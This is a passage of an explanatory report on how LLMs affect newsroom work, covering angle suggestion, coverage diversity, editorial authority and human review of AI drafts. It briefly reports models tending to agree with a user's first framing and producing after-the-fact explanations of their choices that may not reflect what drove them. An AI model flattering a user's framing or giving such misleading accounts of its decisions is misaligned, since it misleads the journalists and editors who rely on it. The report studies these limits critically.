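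The reporter then needs a fact that fits some of the rival explanations but not others. If the council had turned down an $11 million offer from another developer, for example, a need for money could hardly be its main reason for choosing Halden Data. If two explanations still fit, the story should give both.

An LLM can list rival explanations, look up the statute and suggest which records would help decide between the explanations. But if the other developer made the offer over the phone and no document mentions it, someone has to think to ask. The framing of a question can also change the LLM's answer. A journalist at a German public broadcaster, interviewed for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026), described asking an AI tool differently framed questions and getting opposite answers, each supported by sources from the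 same outlet. A reporter who asks why a budget shortfall led Eastmere to sell may well get an answer with good sources, even though the question assumes that the shortfall caused the sale.

### Angles and sources that models suggest

*Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?* (Spangher, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether models choose angles as journalists do. It uses about 250,000 press releases, which companies write to put events in a good light, and 650,000 news articles that covered them. The researchers trained a classifier to find articles that put a release in context and challenged it. Among 6,000 pairs, articles in the top quarter for contradicting their release used a median of nine sources, compared with three in the bottom quarter. Challenging a company's account thus tends to take more reporting.

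The main experiment used 300 articles from the 10% that challenged their press releases most. Four LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, received only the press release and had to identify where it was too positive and suggest angles a reporter could pursue and kinds of sources to consult. GPT-4 then inferred each journalist's angle from the published article and judged which suggestions matched it.

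GPT-4's suggestions included 63% of the angles the journalists took, and 54% of its suggestions matched something in the article. For sources, the figures were 22% and 23%. GPT-3.5 with extra training on journalists' choices did best, with an F1 of 63.6 out of 100 for angles and 27.9 for sources. Two journalists rated the creativity of the suggestions from 1 (a surface rebuttal) to 5 (a new direction). On average, all the models scored below the published articles for both angles and sources.

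Some features of the test favoured the models. Spangher and colleagues checked 60 of GPT-4's matches by hand and agreed with 77%. Where they disagreed, GPT-4 had usually accepted a suggestion that was vague or bundled several ideas together. Other features worked against the models. The human articles were unusually critical, so the models lost to some of the best coverage of press releases, not to the average story. The journalists had also finished their reporting, whereas the models had one document. A good angle that the journalist did not take counted as a miss.

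Many of the failures came from missing background. The models' interpretations of several press releases from Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed after a fraud scandal, showed no trace of the scandal, although it happened before the models' training ended. A reader of a release about 340 job cuts at Theranos needs that history more than anything in the release.

The models date from early 2024, so these are early results. Newer systems can search the web and work through a task in many steps, which should make the Theranos mistake rarer. Lin, El and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, Data2Story, in *Data Journalist Agent*. It runs on Claude Opus 4.7, and it takes a dataset, searches for context, runs the statistics, picks an angle and builds a web page. Without any suggestion from a person, it turned the 2026 World Cup schedule into a story about heat, an angle many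 sports editors would welcome. It found that about four in ten matches were due to take place at venues that the players' union considered an extremely high risk.

The team also gave it the data behind 18 published articles from *The Economist*, the visual-essay site The Pudding and a community project for data analysts. On average, 50.4% of the claims in the human article had a counterpart on the same topic in the system's version, and 35.1% of the system's claims had one in the human article. These figures measure shared topics more than shared questions. The comparison also favours the system, because in 14 of the 18 cases its article cited the human article it was compared with.

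Of 53 people who each compared an AI version of a story with a human one without knowing which was which, 39 preferred the AI version, 13 preferred the human one and one saw no difference. The AI versions also scored higher on all five criteria, including the value of their insight. But Data2Story's weakness was leaving out explanations, which readers can't detect by comparing two finished pages. A human reporter had used data on repair cafés, where volunteers mend broken things, to write about manufacturers that keep mechanics away from diagnostic tools and parts. Data2Story ranked items by how often volunteers could fix them (knives did much better than printers) but didn't explain the difference. In a story about how little football managers matter, *The Economist* compared managers with star players, while Data2Story's chart showed only the managers.

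Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps to reporting that lies outside the data. That is probably only part of the reason, since the system could search the web, where the dispute over the right to repair is easy to find, and a dataset can show the effect of star players. In both cases, the missing explanation or comparison was not apparent from the numbers alone.

At the *New York Times*, reporters still choose the questions. In *Epstein Files Engine*, Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that searches about three million pages on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which the US Department of Justice released in January 2026. A reporter asks a question, and the agent turns it into database searches and returns an answer with citations to check. It also searches the newspaper's archive and matches duplicate documents to show reporters what is new. More than 100 journalists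 used it, and it contributed to at least 20 published stories. These figures measure use, and there is no comparison with what the reporters would have found without the agent. The archive search does supply some of the background that the models in the press-release test lacked.

### How journalists plan their sources

The weak results on sources raise the question of how journalists choose them. In *Explaining Mixtures of Sources in News Articles*, Spangher, Youn and colleagues (2024) tried to infer a journalist's plan for choosing sources from the finished story. They labeled the sources in 90,000 articles using eight schemes. One, affiliation, labels sources by the group they belong to, such as government, business or a union. Another, stance, labels them by whether they support or dispute the main point. The researchers took the scheme whose labels best predicted an article's text as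 its likely plan.

Affiliation and stance explained the articles best overall, and affiliation was the best fit for 42% of them. Two experienced journalists guessed the plans behind 120 articles and mostly agreed with the method. The researchers could also predict the best scheme from the headline alone, with a score of 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Since editors write headlines after the reporting, this doesn't show that the mix of sources was predictable beforehand.

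A source's stance was hard to predict from an article's other sources. The researchers suggest this may be because reporters don't know who will agree until they have talked to them. This limits any tool that proposes sources. A model can sensibly suggest calling the two families who lease the Eastmere land, but one family might be about to retire and be happy with the sale. A reporter who called them only to find an opponent could easily leave that answer out.

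### Whether AI makes coverage more alike

Journalists use LLMs to look further than they otherwise would. A reporter in China told Yu and colleagues that ChatGPT and Claude help her form a rough idea of angles that others haven't covered, and a German editor noted that journalists fall into routines such as calling the same familiar experts. Their study is based on 16 interviews, so it can't show how common these uses are.

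Research on product ideas gives a further reason for optimism. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an LLM's ideas were better on average than students' ideas and seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. An editor who needs one good angle benefits from a long list, because the only drawback of bad suggestions is the time it takes to reject them.

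The same interviews also include the opposite complaint. One journalist tells models to think beyond the structure she proposes, because they tend to agree with the user's first approach. When the reporter in China researched a subject she had covered before, the AI's answer consisted entirely of her own earlier stories. Even a varied list may be much the same as the one every other editor receives. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the LLM's ideas resembled one another more than the students' did.

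Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measured what happens as more people use the same model. One of their tasks was close to a reporter's, because participants had to propose explanations for an odd event, such as stars disappearing from the sky one by one. People working alone suggested a cloud, aliens and an artist erasing an illusion, while the model's answers kept returning to dark matter. Answers that people wrote with the model's help were better on average but more alike. The variety of a whole set of answers depends on the share of people who use the model, x:

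variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

Here H is the average difference between two answers written without AI, A the average difference between two written with it, and M the average difference between one of each. If H and M are both 0.6 and A is 0.3, variety falls from 0.6 to 0.525 when half the people use the model, and to 0.3 when everyone does. The second half of the adopters reduces variety three times as much as the first, so a study of newsrooms early in adoption could find little change and be a poor guide to later effects.

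Variety can also rise at first, if the existing coverage is uniform and AI text differs from it. With H at 0.2, M at 0.3 and A at 0.15, variety rises to about 0.24 when half the writers use the model, then falls to 0.15 when all of them do. Johansen and Baumann (2025) found a similar pattern in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, a simulation in which LLMs rewrote part of a set of 104,761 Danish news articles from 2022. Much Danish coverage relies on copy from one news agency, and articles on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.838, where 1 means identical content. After an LLM replaced half of them with rewrites of other articles, similarity fell to 0.809. After two more rounds it had risen to 0.821, because most comparisons were now between two AI-written articles. When the researchers removed the agency-based articles,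 the remaining coverage was more varied, and AI rewriting made it more alike.

The added variety was of little use to readers. Given the same agency article, DeepSeek-V3.2 left out 25.4% of the names of people, places and organisations, while a human journalist left out 11.8%. The instructions that made coverage more varied generally also removed more of the sources' names and figures. The simulation also concerns rewriting, which mostly keeps the original angle, so it can't show whether newsrooms that consult the same model will pursue the same questions. The explanation task comes closer to testing this, and its results support the worry that they will.

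How people use the model affects how varied the ideas are. In the explanation task, ideas stayed more varied when people could discuss them with the AI, and when the AI drew on several models or personas. For product ideas, newer models gave more varied suggestions than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Assigning random personas or constraints and pooling models from different companies closed most of the remaining gap. Pooling may help less with longer texts, since *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that fiction by LLMs from different families is more alike than fiction by people. An editor could apply these methods to Eastmere by writing down two or three angles before opening the chatbot, then asking separately for the questions that a tax lawyer, a farm historian and a tenant would raise.

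None of these methods adds a source that the model can't find or doesn't bring up. Yu and colleagues asked three AI systems an open question that a publicly available German investigation answered. Two didn't find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones, but all three answered correctly once they had the link. A reporter can supply such a link only if they already know of the source.

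## Whether editorial judgement can be delegated

Editors choosing leads, facts, frames or angles tend to get stuck when two things they care about conflict and no rule settles which should take priority. Editorial judgement is weighing the two and reaching a decision in a particular case, with limited time, space and knowledge.

The Eastmere editor needs judgement to decide when to publish the story about the field owned by a council member's brother-in-law. Suppose the sale becomes final on Friday and the council member still hasn't returned the reporter's calls. Residents have a strong interest in learning about the field before then, but the council member also has a strong interest in replying first, and may have an innocent explanation. The paper's rules require the reporter to ask for a reply, and the reporter has asked twice. Even if the rules set a 24-hour limit, the editor would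 still have to decide whether to make an exception for this story.

Editorial judgement in this sense can be bad. In 1974 the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. The University of Oregon's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* reproduces the passage in which the court counted a paper's choice of material, its limits on size and content, and its treatment of public officials, "whether fair or unfair", as editorial control and judgement.

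### Taste, rules and predictions

Mr. Gates rejected one dispatch with the note "Don't care for suicides", which expresses a personal taste that a colleague couldn't argue with. Another editor might leave out the same dispatch because detailed reports of a suicide can lead to others. The paper would look identical, but a colleague could dispute this reason, or point out that the man died in a police cell and that readers ought to know.

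Writing an editorial rule takes judgement, but applying it usually takes very little. Redazione Zero's ban on crime stories is easy to apply in most cases. If prosecutors charge a mayor with taking bribes, though, somebody has to decide whether the people who wrote the charter would have wanted the ban to cover that story.

Most tests of AI on editorial tasks measure how well a model predicts experts' decisions. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three models with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets against fixed criteria. The models did not have those criteria, yet they agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. They also tended to mark right-leaning outlets as unreliable when NewsGuard did not. The models matched more than 90% of Media Bias Fact Check's ratings of low- and high-credibility outlets. But GPT-4o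 mini called 75% of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable and Llama 3.1 called 66% unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more balanced.

These models are old, and newer ones may do better in the middle of the scale. But the results illustrate how a system can agree with experts in clear cases by using a different method, perhaps partly by relying on an outlet's politics, and then make mistakes in cases that need weighing.

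A prediction about what an editor will do is wrong if the editor does something else, whereas a judgement, including the editor's own, is wrong if there were better reasons for another decision.

Plenty of human editing is close to prediction. A new copy editor who asks what the boss would do is predicting, and many of the passive wire editors in Wisconsin probably were too. According to *In Our Image*, when Chua told Claude to act as an editor, it described its approach as "reasoning by analogy to editorial work I've seen", an answer many people on a busy desk could also have given.

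### The claim that only humans can supply it

Many journalists hold that judgement is the part of the job that AI can't take over. Arab News' *Automation is testing journalism, not ending it*, a column from inside a newsroom, locates the profession's lasting value in deciding what deserves prominence, what needs checking and what to leave unpublished. Writers seldom spell out why a machine couldn't decide these things. Their reasons amount to roughly this argument:

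1. Editorial judgement draws on knowledge that nobody can write down.
2. It requires a stake in the community that the story is about.
3. It requires someone who can be blamed for the result.
4. AI systems learn from recorded material, belong to no community and cannot be blamed.
5. So only humans can supply editorial judgement.

Stenbom Swedling, in *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable* (2026), calls the industry's belief that it is irreplaceable "near dogmatic" and argues that this belief keeps media leaders from working out which human contributions are worth protecting. Each of the three requirements does face a serious objection.

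Editors can write down a good deal of their unwritten knowledge when they have to. The European broadcasters gave their editors short definitions of each value and trusted them to fill in the rest. Mel and Noir had to write longer versions with examples for the models. The Northwestern team could likewise have added the reporter's unstated criteria to its prompt once it had seen them in the errors.

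*Editorial Alignment* (2026) describes workshops that used this method deliberately. Encyclopedia editors put their own standards into words by explaining what was wrong with a model's answers. They agreed, for example, that an answer shouldn't work through a question in order and reach its conclusion only at the end. The method would transfer easily to news, although news editors work under more deadline pressure. Models can also learn from examples of editors' decisions, as well as from written instructions.

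Disagreement among editors is a bigger problem for the claim that their judgement rests on knowledge too subtle to put into words. If they shared such knowledge, they should reach similar verdicts, but the broadcasters' editors often didn't, and a model can come close to their average. Some of what editors can't write down may be only personal taste.

Defenders of human editorial judgement can answer that experts in many fields disagree about hard cases, and that averaging suits scores better than decisions. Suppose half of a panel would name the council member before Friday and half would hold the detail back. A compromise would be to report that a relative of one of the four members who voted yes owns the next field. Hardly any editor would choose that, because it puts three uninvolved people under suspicion. A model could pick a side instead, but an evenly divided panel gives it no reason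 to prefer either.

Defenders can also point to knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. An editor who has covered the council for ten years may know that a particular member never returns calls, even on uncontroversial subjects, so two unanswered calls mean very little. A model with only the reporter's notes would miss this, but it could use the information if someone added it to the notes. This is a real weakness in current practice, but it is no reason to think that a machine could never weigh the case well.

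**A stake in the community** is probably the weakest of the requirements, though it sounds the most human. In an interview with Ramaa Sharma for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), David Caswell recalled working for the BBC during the referendum on leaving the European Union. "We missed Brexit," he said, because the newsroom all lived inside the M25, the motorway that circles London, and did not see how angry half the country was. Those journalists had as large a stake in the result as anyone, but their own community made it harder for them to see the others. An Eastmere editor with thirty years' experience may likewise play golf with Halden Data's lawyer. National editors, meanwhile, make decisions every day about towns they have never visited.

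Software can help to find such blind spots. Reading figures at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* showed that women read little of its politics coverage. Martin Schori, who worked there on AI, told Sharma that the way the paper covered politics was a likelier explanation than women not liking the subject. A model might well suggest both explanations, but it is up to the people who run the paper to act on Schori's by admitting a fault and changing the coverage.

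The part of this requirement that holds up is having something to lose. The Eastmere editor will meet the council member and the farmer at the supermarket next week, which is a reason to take care over Friday's decision. This is more a matter of being exposed to consequences than of knowing something, so it has more to do with blame.

Editors already answer for work they did not do, such as agency copy and earnings reports generated from templates, and they could answer for an LLM's choices in the same way. An interviewee in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability* (2026), a study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, accepted that the organisation is responsible for whatever an LLM writes, but added that "it's easier to hold people accountable than it is with a chatbot".

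Both halves of that remark seem right. A company can print a correction and pay damages whether a person or a model made the mistake. Inside a newsroom, though, blame also affects later decisions. An editor who wrongly exposed the council member would have to defend the decision to colleagues, would remember it, and might lose their job. The newsroom can rewrite a model's instructions or replace the model, which may prevent a repeat just as well. But if an editor asks the model why it chose to publish, it will generate an explanation on the spot that may not describe what led to the choice, and the model has nothing to lose if nobody accepts that explanation.

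### Ability and standing

The argument about unwritten knowledge concerns ability, or how good a decision the system can reach, while the argument about blame concerns standing, or whether the decision counts as the newspaper's own, with someone to answer for it. A spectator with a better view than the referee may be right about every penalty, but the referee's decision still stands. A stake in the community matters to both ability and standing, since local knowledge improves decisions and having something to lose makes a person answerable.

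Improvements in AI models affect only their ability to make editorial judgements. Given good notes, models may soon handle the Friday question as well as most editors, if they don't already. Journalists who rest their whole case on ability will have a weaker case with each new model. Stenbom Swedling expects fewer tasks to depend on human capabilities but holds that questions of what is fair or meaningful "are not computational problems, even if they can be approximated statistically". If the approximation becomes good enough, though, readers won't be able to tell a model's judgement from an editor's in the published text, and the difference will be in who answers for the story.

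American judges have raised a similar question about social media companies. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. In a concurring opinion quoted at length by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and simply ask it to remove hateful content. She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if an LLM decides what is hateful, a question that would apply even if the LLM made no errors.

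The court also declined to rule on algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. According to the JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal, lower courts have since cited that exception in cases against Meta and TikTok. A newspaper's position differs from a platform's, but a newspaper whose homepage merely followed clicks would find it harder to claim that an editor had chosen the stories on it.

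A publisher could reply, with some justification, that choosing the software was itself an editorial choice. An owner can give the right to decide to anyone or anything, as Redazione Zero's publisher did, but the duty to answer for those decisions stays with the owner because an AI system has no money to pay and no job to lose. The conclusion that only humans can supply editorial judgement is therefore too strong. It is more defensible to say that software can make editorial decisions but only people and their organisations can answer for them.

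### Three parts of editorial authority

If the right to decide can move while the duty to answer stays behind, it helps to treat them separately. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, define editorial authority as a combination of three things:

- decision rights, or who chooses what the outlet publishes;
- epistemic warrant, or whose claims to knowledge people recognise as legitimate;
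- responsibility, or who can be held accountable for the outcome.

They argue that AI is moving authority away from journalists in two directions at once.

The inward shift moves editorial judgement to the LLMs that journalists use. It happens through habit, without a newsroom policy. People often trust a computer's output more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. An LLM can also imitate a publication's style, and because copy in that style has normally been through an editor, a journalist may wrongly assume that the draft has been checked. Rejecting or heavily revising a fluent draft can take more effort than writing one from scratch, so the model's opening and emphasis are more likely to survive. If the output includes a claim that the chosen sources "ensure balance", the journalist may feel reassured without learning how the model chose them. The journalist gradually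 becomes a validator who still answers for the story but has less control over it.

Control shifts outward to the companies that supply the models, the computing and the channels through which readers find news. Publishers already depended on large platforms for their audience and much of their income, and many now depend on technology companies for production as well. Small newsrooms have the least power to negotiate. In larger newsrooms, some decisions also pass from editors to managers and technical staff. If the Eastmere paper's supplier updated its model and the council reports began to open with jobs instead of the price, nobody at the paper would have decided on the change.

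Ole Reissmann, director of AI at the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, told the Reuters Institute he worries that an AI system the magazine doesn't control takes its journalism apart, reassembles it and then "attaches our name and our brand to it". Publishers have some room to resist. Factchequeado, a fact-checking outlet for Spanish speakers in the United States, chose a supplier based in Spain partly so that European data protection standards would apply, and negotiated regular automated testing of its chatbot.

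The review covers 209 records published between 1955 and 2025. Sorrentino and colleagues searched the literature methodically but let the themes emerge from their reading, and they acknowledge that other reviewers might have organised the material differently. Much of their support for the inward shift comes from research on how people in general respond to computers. This makes the shift plausible in newsrooms but doesn't measure how far it has gone, and they call for studies that would. It is also a little imprecise to say that authority moves to a model, because the right to decide can move, and perhaps some of the credibility, but responsibility does not. Most of the problems they describe come from separating the right to decide from responsibility for the decision.

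The table applies their three parts to three common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Decision rights | Grounds for being believed | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, as on the Cleveland rewrite desk | The editor decides whether to publish, but the model makes the first choice of facts, order and frame | The reporter's sources, and checks on the draft | The reporter and editor, including for choices that neither noticed |
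| AI ranks leads or finished stories | The editor picks from the top of the list, and whoever wrote the scoring instructions decides what gets there | The scoring criteria, and tests against editors' choices | The editor for what runs, but in practice hardly anyone for what stays at the bottom |
| AI publishes alone, as on much of Alaska News | The software decides on each story, within limits that the owner sets | The documents behind the story, and the site's record of correcting errors | The publisher, usually after the story is out |

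Ranking can hide a decision from an editor, even though it looks like the most modest of these uses because a person still makes every visible choice. An editor who never scrolls down to the anonymous email about the field doesn't know there was a decision to make. When software publishes alone, it is at least clear that the software decided and who owns it. But nobody weighs the individual case before publication, which matters little for a routine filing and a great deal for the council member.

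Readers may care more about why they should believe a story than about who made the editorial decisions, which the table's second column covers. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, in CJR's *Should the Press ‘Run Toward’ AI* (2026), asks what would distinguish journalism from the work of anyone else who uses an LLM to create content. Tom Rosenstiel, a journalism professor whose new book argues that the press should run towards AI, doesn't want it to write stories either. He would use it, for example, to check whether coverage neglects some communities or to find politicians' claims that need checking. A news site can answer Radsch's question well when a story rests on a reporter's own sources, but much less convincingly when it rewrites public documents that any reader could paste into a chatbot.

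The same technology can fit different rows of the table. Stenbom Swedling imagines two ways of covering company earnings with AI agents. In one, the agents collect the filings, write the articles and publish them at once, and journalists are there mainly to take the blame. In the other, the agents prepare basic reports and flag unusual patterns, while reporters decide what is significant, interview people and choose what to investigate further. Both save time, but only the second leaves reporters in control of the decisions they answer for. It also costs more, and Stenbom Swedling thinks the industry is drifting towards the cheaper version without intending to.

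Sorrentino and colleagues mainly propose involving journalists earlier, when a newsroom sets the prompts, the limits on training data and the tests a tool must pass. If journalists only approve or edit the output, they remain validators. This remedy has limits because a newsroom can adapt a general-purpose model but has little influence over how its maker builds it, and managers can consult journalists only to endorse a decision already made. Early involvement also means that journalists exercise their judgement when writing rules, so the newsroom still needs someone to notice cases the rules don't fit.

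### What people in newsrooms report

In three interview studies, news workers described how AI is changing their work, and only one study found them firmly in control. Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *On Controlled Change*, draw on 13 interviews with journalists, editors and innovation managers at Dutch newspapers, broadcasters and other media companies. They conclude that journalists were managing AI's arrival. Newsrooms wrote guidelines they expected to keep revising, and staff experimented with the tools and judged for themselves where the tools fell short. One newsroom drew up a wish list for its IT department and held an evening session to write prompts together. One journalist had asked ChatGPT to suggest articles about a year of war in Ukraine and found some of its ten suggestions useful.

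Several interviewees argued for human judgement. One objected to having a model summarise a 30-page document, saying "I get paid for thinking and critically reviewing documents". Dodds and colleagues find that journalists did not see AI as an inherent threat to their authority, and saw themselves becoming supervisors of its output.

The interviews took place between May and August 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and there was not yet much to control. The phrase "controlled change" also came from an editor-in-chief describing the newsroom's own policy, and people in charge of a change have an obvious reason to call it controlled.

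For *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 managers, editors and reporters at regional news organisations in China. Reporters used chatbots such as Qwen and DeepSeek privately, and colleagues rarely knew when. One editor described wondering whether a draft had come from AI and then having to check it as though it had. A manager spoke of "two black boxes stacked on top of each other", because editors could not see what the reporter had asked or how the model had produced its answer. Some reporters were ashamed of using AI, and one compared it to cheating in an exam.

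The managers knew that journalists were using AI unofficially and mostly left it alone. Their organisations were investing in AI systems, partly to meet the government's expectations, but had no shared rules on how teams should use AI. One senior manager hesitated to set a policy because, as long as the use is unofficial, the individual journalist is responsible when something goes wrong. Once there is a policy, the journalist can reply, "I was just following the policy". In the terms of the authority framework, this keeps responsibility with the reporter by refusing to settle who decides. It also supports the idea that authority can move inward without anyone granting it. Reporters saw that this was unfair, and one complained that organisations were offloading risk onto individuals.

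The third study, Simon's *Rationalisation of the news* (2025), is the largest, but most of its interviews predate LLMs in the newsroom. Simon interviewed 143 people at 34 leading publishers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, 121 of them between June 2021 and December 2022. He interviewed the other 22 in the following year or so to capture the effects of ChatGPT. He found publishers using AI at every stage from gathering news to distributing it, for aims they already had, such as saving time and winning subscribers.

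He describes the overall effect as rationalisation, the sociologist Max Weber's term. It means that calculation, predictable procedures and the efficient pursuit of goals spread into areas that custom or personal judgement used to govern. One interviewee said that analysts tell homepage editors when the story in second position is drawing fewer readers than it should, and "then it is up to them to say that doesn't matter". The editors still have the right to decide, but only one of the values they weigh is now measured. An editor who wants to keep a dull but important story near the top has to argue against the readership figures, and will probably do so less often on a busy day.

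Rationalisation does not necessarily reduce the need for judgement. At one American organisation, a neural network found obscure laws hidden in congressional bills, which gave a reporter a new subject to cover. Simon holds that AI has not so far changed journalism's purpose. However, if newsrooms keep putting measurable aims ahead of others, that purpose could change without anybody deciding that it should.

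Simon acknowledges that people's accounts of their work can differ from what they do, and that his study can't measure the size of AI's effects. Publishers told him that AI recommendations drew 10% to 30% more clicks than editors' choices, but he couldn't verify this. Deference to a machine is especially hard to find through interviews, because an editor who has adopted a model's emphasis without noticing can't report it. The samples are also selective. Xiao and colleagues recruited only people who already used AI in their work, 17 of them through the researchers' own contacts, so the study can't show how common private use is in Chinese newsrooms. Interviews are still useful for learning people's reasoning, since usage statistics wouldn't have revealed why that manager preferred to have no policy.

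A newsroom could learn how much judgement its editors have handed over by comparing each AI draft with the published story and counting how often somebody changed the opening, restored a missing fact or overruled a ranking. The Chinese newsrooms had no such record because most reporters used outside chatbots, and nothing logged when or how they used them. Even a complete record would leave some doubt, because an editor may have left a draft unchanged after checking it carefully or may have been too tired to notice its faults.

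## What human review of AI output can catch

An editor who publishes an AI draft unchanged may have skimmed it, compared it with the reporter's notes, or planned the story independently and found that the model had made the same choices. Newsrooms call all three human review, or keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks AI output before publication, but each catches different faults.

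Approving means reading only the draft and deciding whether it is fit to publish. The reviewer looks for sentences that read badly, seem unlikely or could bring a lawsuit. Checking against sources means finding each claim in the notes, documents or recordings. Redoing the choice means going back to the material, deciding what the story should include and how it should open, and only then comparing that decision with the draft. Approving a short news story might take a minute and checking it ten, while redoing the choice can take as long as the original planning.

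### Three faults in one Eastmere draft

The main argument for caution about human review is that the reviewer sees what the model wrote but not what it left out. Checking each sentence of a draft against the source exposes false statements but not missing facts, as with the two summaries of the Eastmere vote. Only someone who knows the material, or goes back to it, will notice an omission. This check doesn't expose a frame either, because every sentence of a framed draft may match the source. Reviewers notice a frame mainly when they see another way of telling the story.

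Suppose a model has turned the ten Eastmere facts into this item:

> Eastmere will gain 60 permanent jobs and $3.1 million a year in property tax after its council voted 4–3 on Tuesday to sell 212 acres of farmland to Halden Data. The data center could use 400,000 gallons of water a day.

The permit application gives the water figure only for the hottest days. The item also leaves out the 31 people who work at the company's other center, and its opening presents the sale as good news.

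| Fault | Approving | Checking against the notes | Redoing the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong water figure | Unlikely to catch it, because the number sounds plausible | Catches it | Catches it only if the editor looks up the water figure |
| Missing 31 jobs | Misses it | Catches it only if the editor also looks for unused notes | Catches it |
| Opening with the gains | Catches it if the editor recognises a company's version of events | Misses it | Catches it if the editor would have opened differently |
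| A fact that never reached the notes | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the editor knows it from elsewhere |

Redoing the choice of what to include is the most thorough kind of review, but it can still miss a simple false figure. An editor who decides that the story needs the vote, the price and the company's record may never check the water figure. The two slower kinds of review therefore complement each other.

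The argument is also somewhat too strong, because an experienced editor who knows what stories of this kind usually need can partly make up for not knowing the material. The editor has other versions of the story in mind and may recognise a press-release opening without seeing a second draft. They may also ask whether Halden Data has made such promises before, even if they have never heard of the center in the next county.

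A reviewer who starts from the draft or the notes cannot see that an AI tool never returned a relevant source during the reporter's research. Yu and colleagues call this a limit of human approval. The journalists they interviewed mostly treated such gaps as technical faults that better prompts or newer models would fix.

### Tests from medicine and scientific writing

Medicine has better experiments on this than journalism, because AI tools now draft clinical notes and there is often a transcript to compare them with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a second LLM can review such notes. They built 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing a single fault, and counted how often the LLM scored the faulty copy lower. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight setups of the reviewing LLM, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the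 copy had an added or altered statement, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

Rewording the instructions and letting several models vote made little difference. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the model still overlooked most of the notes with a missing fact. One version of this method found 24.6% of those notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. Another found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

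The evidence on human reviewers is less clear. Fox and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. It appears to be a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors in that study reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts entirely unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

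The doctors did poorly at catching both false statements and missing facts, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that omissions are always harder to notice. Reviewers who only approve a draft may miss both at similar rates, and false statements may become easier to catch than omissions only once the reviewer opens the source. The doctors also knew what a reply to a given complaint should contain, which would have helped them notice omissions.

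People who know a field can find many omissions when that is their task. Lin and colleagues' paper on hospital summaries cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. The journalists in the EBU's study found more accuracy problems than context problems, but they had to judge answers on many subjects they had not covered.

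There is little evidence on how human review affects frames. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) scored texts before and after people edited them. Editing AI drafts significantly changed the scores for agency and economy of wording, but the framing score moved by only 0.02, which could easily be chance. Editing human drafts hardly changed the framing score either, so people may keep a draft's frame whether a person or an AI wrote it. The study covers scientific writing, and its framing score may not measure what Entman meant by a frame.

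Software can give reviewers different accounts of the same news to compare. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a system that writes summaries from different stances, shows them side by side and marks the sentences it classifies as biased. The evaluation covers the quality of the summaries and the bias labels, but not whether editors notice more when they use the system.

### Review times in Norway

Publishers often promise human review without knowing how much time it takes. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked people at three Norwegian news organisations about this. None had measured it, so their answers are estimates. Trattner runs a media research center that two of the organisations, Schibsted Media and its regional daily *Bergens Tidende*, help fund, and is preparing a grant application with the third, the small local paper *Fjell-Ljom*.

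At VG, Norway's largest newspaper and also part of Schibsted, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks every suggestion before a journalist sees it. In October 2026 it rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. If VG's rate was similar, more than 30 suggestions a day never reached its journalists. A journalist then checks what remains, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. The rejection rate doesn't show how good the second model is, because the model may also reject sound headlines and pass weak ones. Fox and colleagues' results suggest it is more likely to catch a headline that contradicts the article than one that leaves out the main point.

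*Bergens Tidende* is the better test of how long review takes. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper does not currently let AI write these stories, but it uses AI to write a short version of each finished one. The reporter checks the short version, which takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes by the development editor's estimate, and an editor's review adds another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. About one in ten AI versions needs a fix.

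The table works out what this saves, on the pessimistic assumption that every fix means writing the short version again by hand.

| Minutes per story | Least favourable | Middle | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Reporter's check | 2 | 1 | about 0 |
| Rewriting one in ten, averaged over all stories | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
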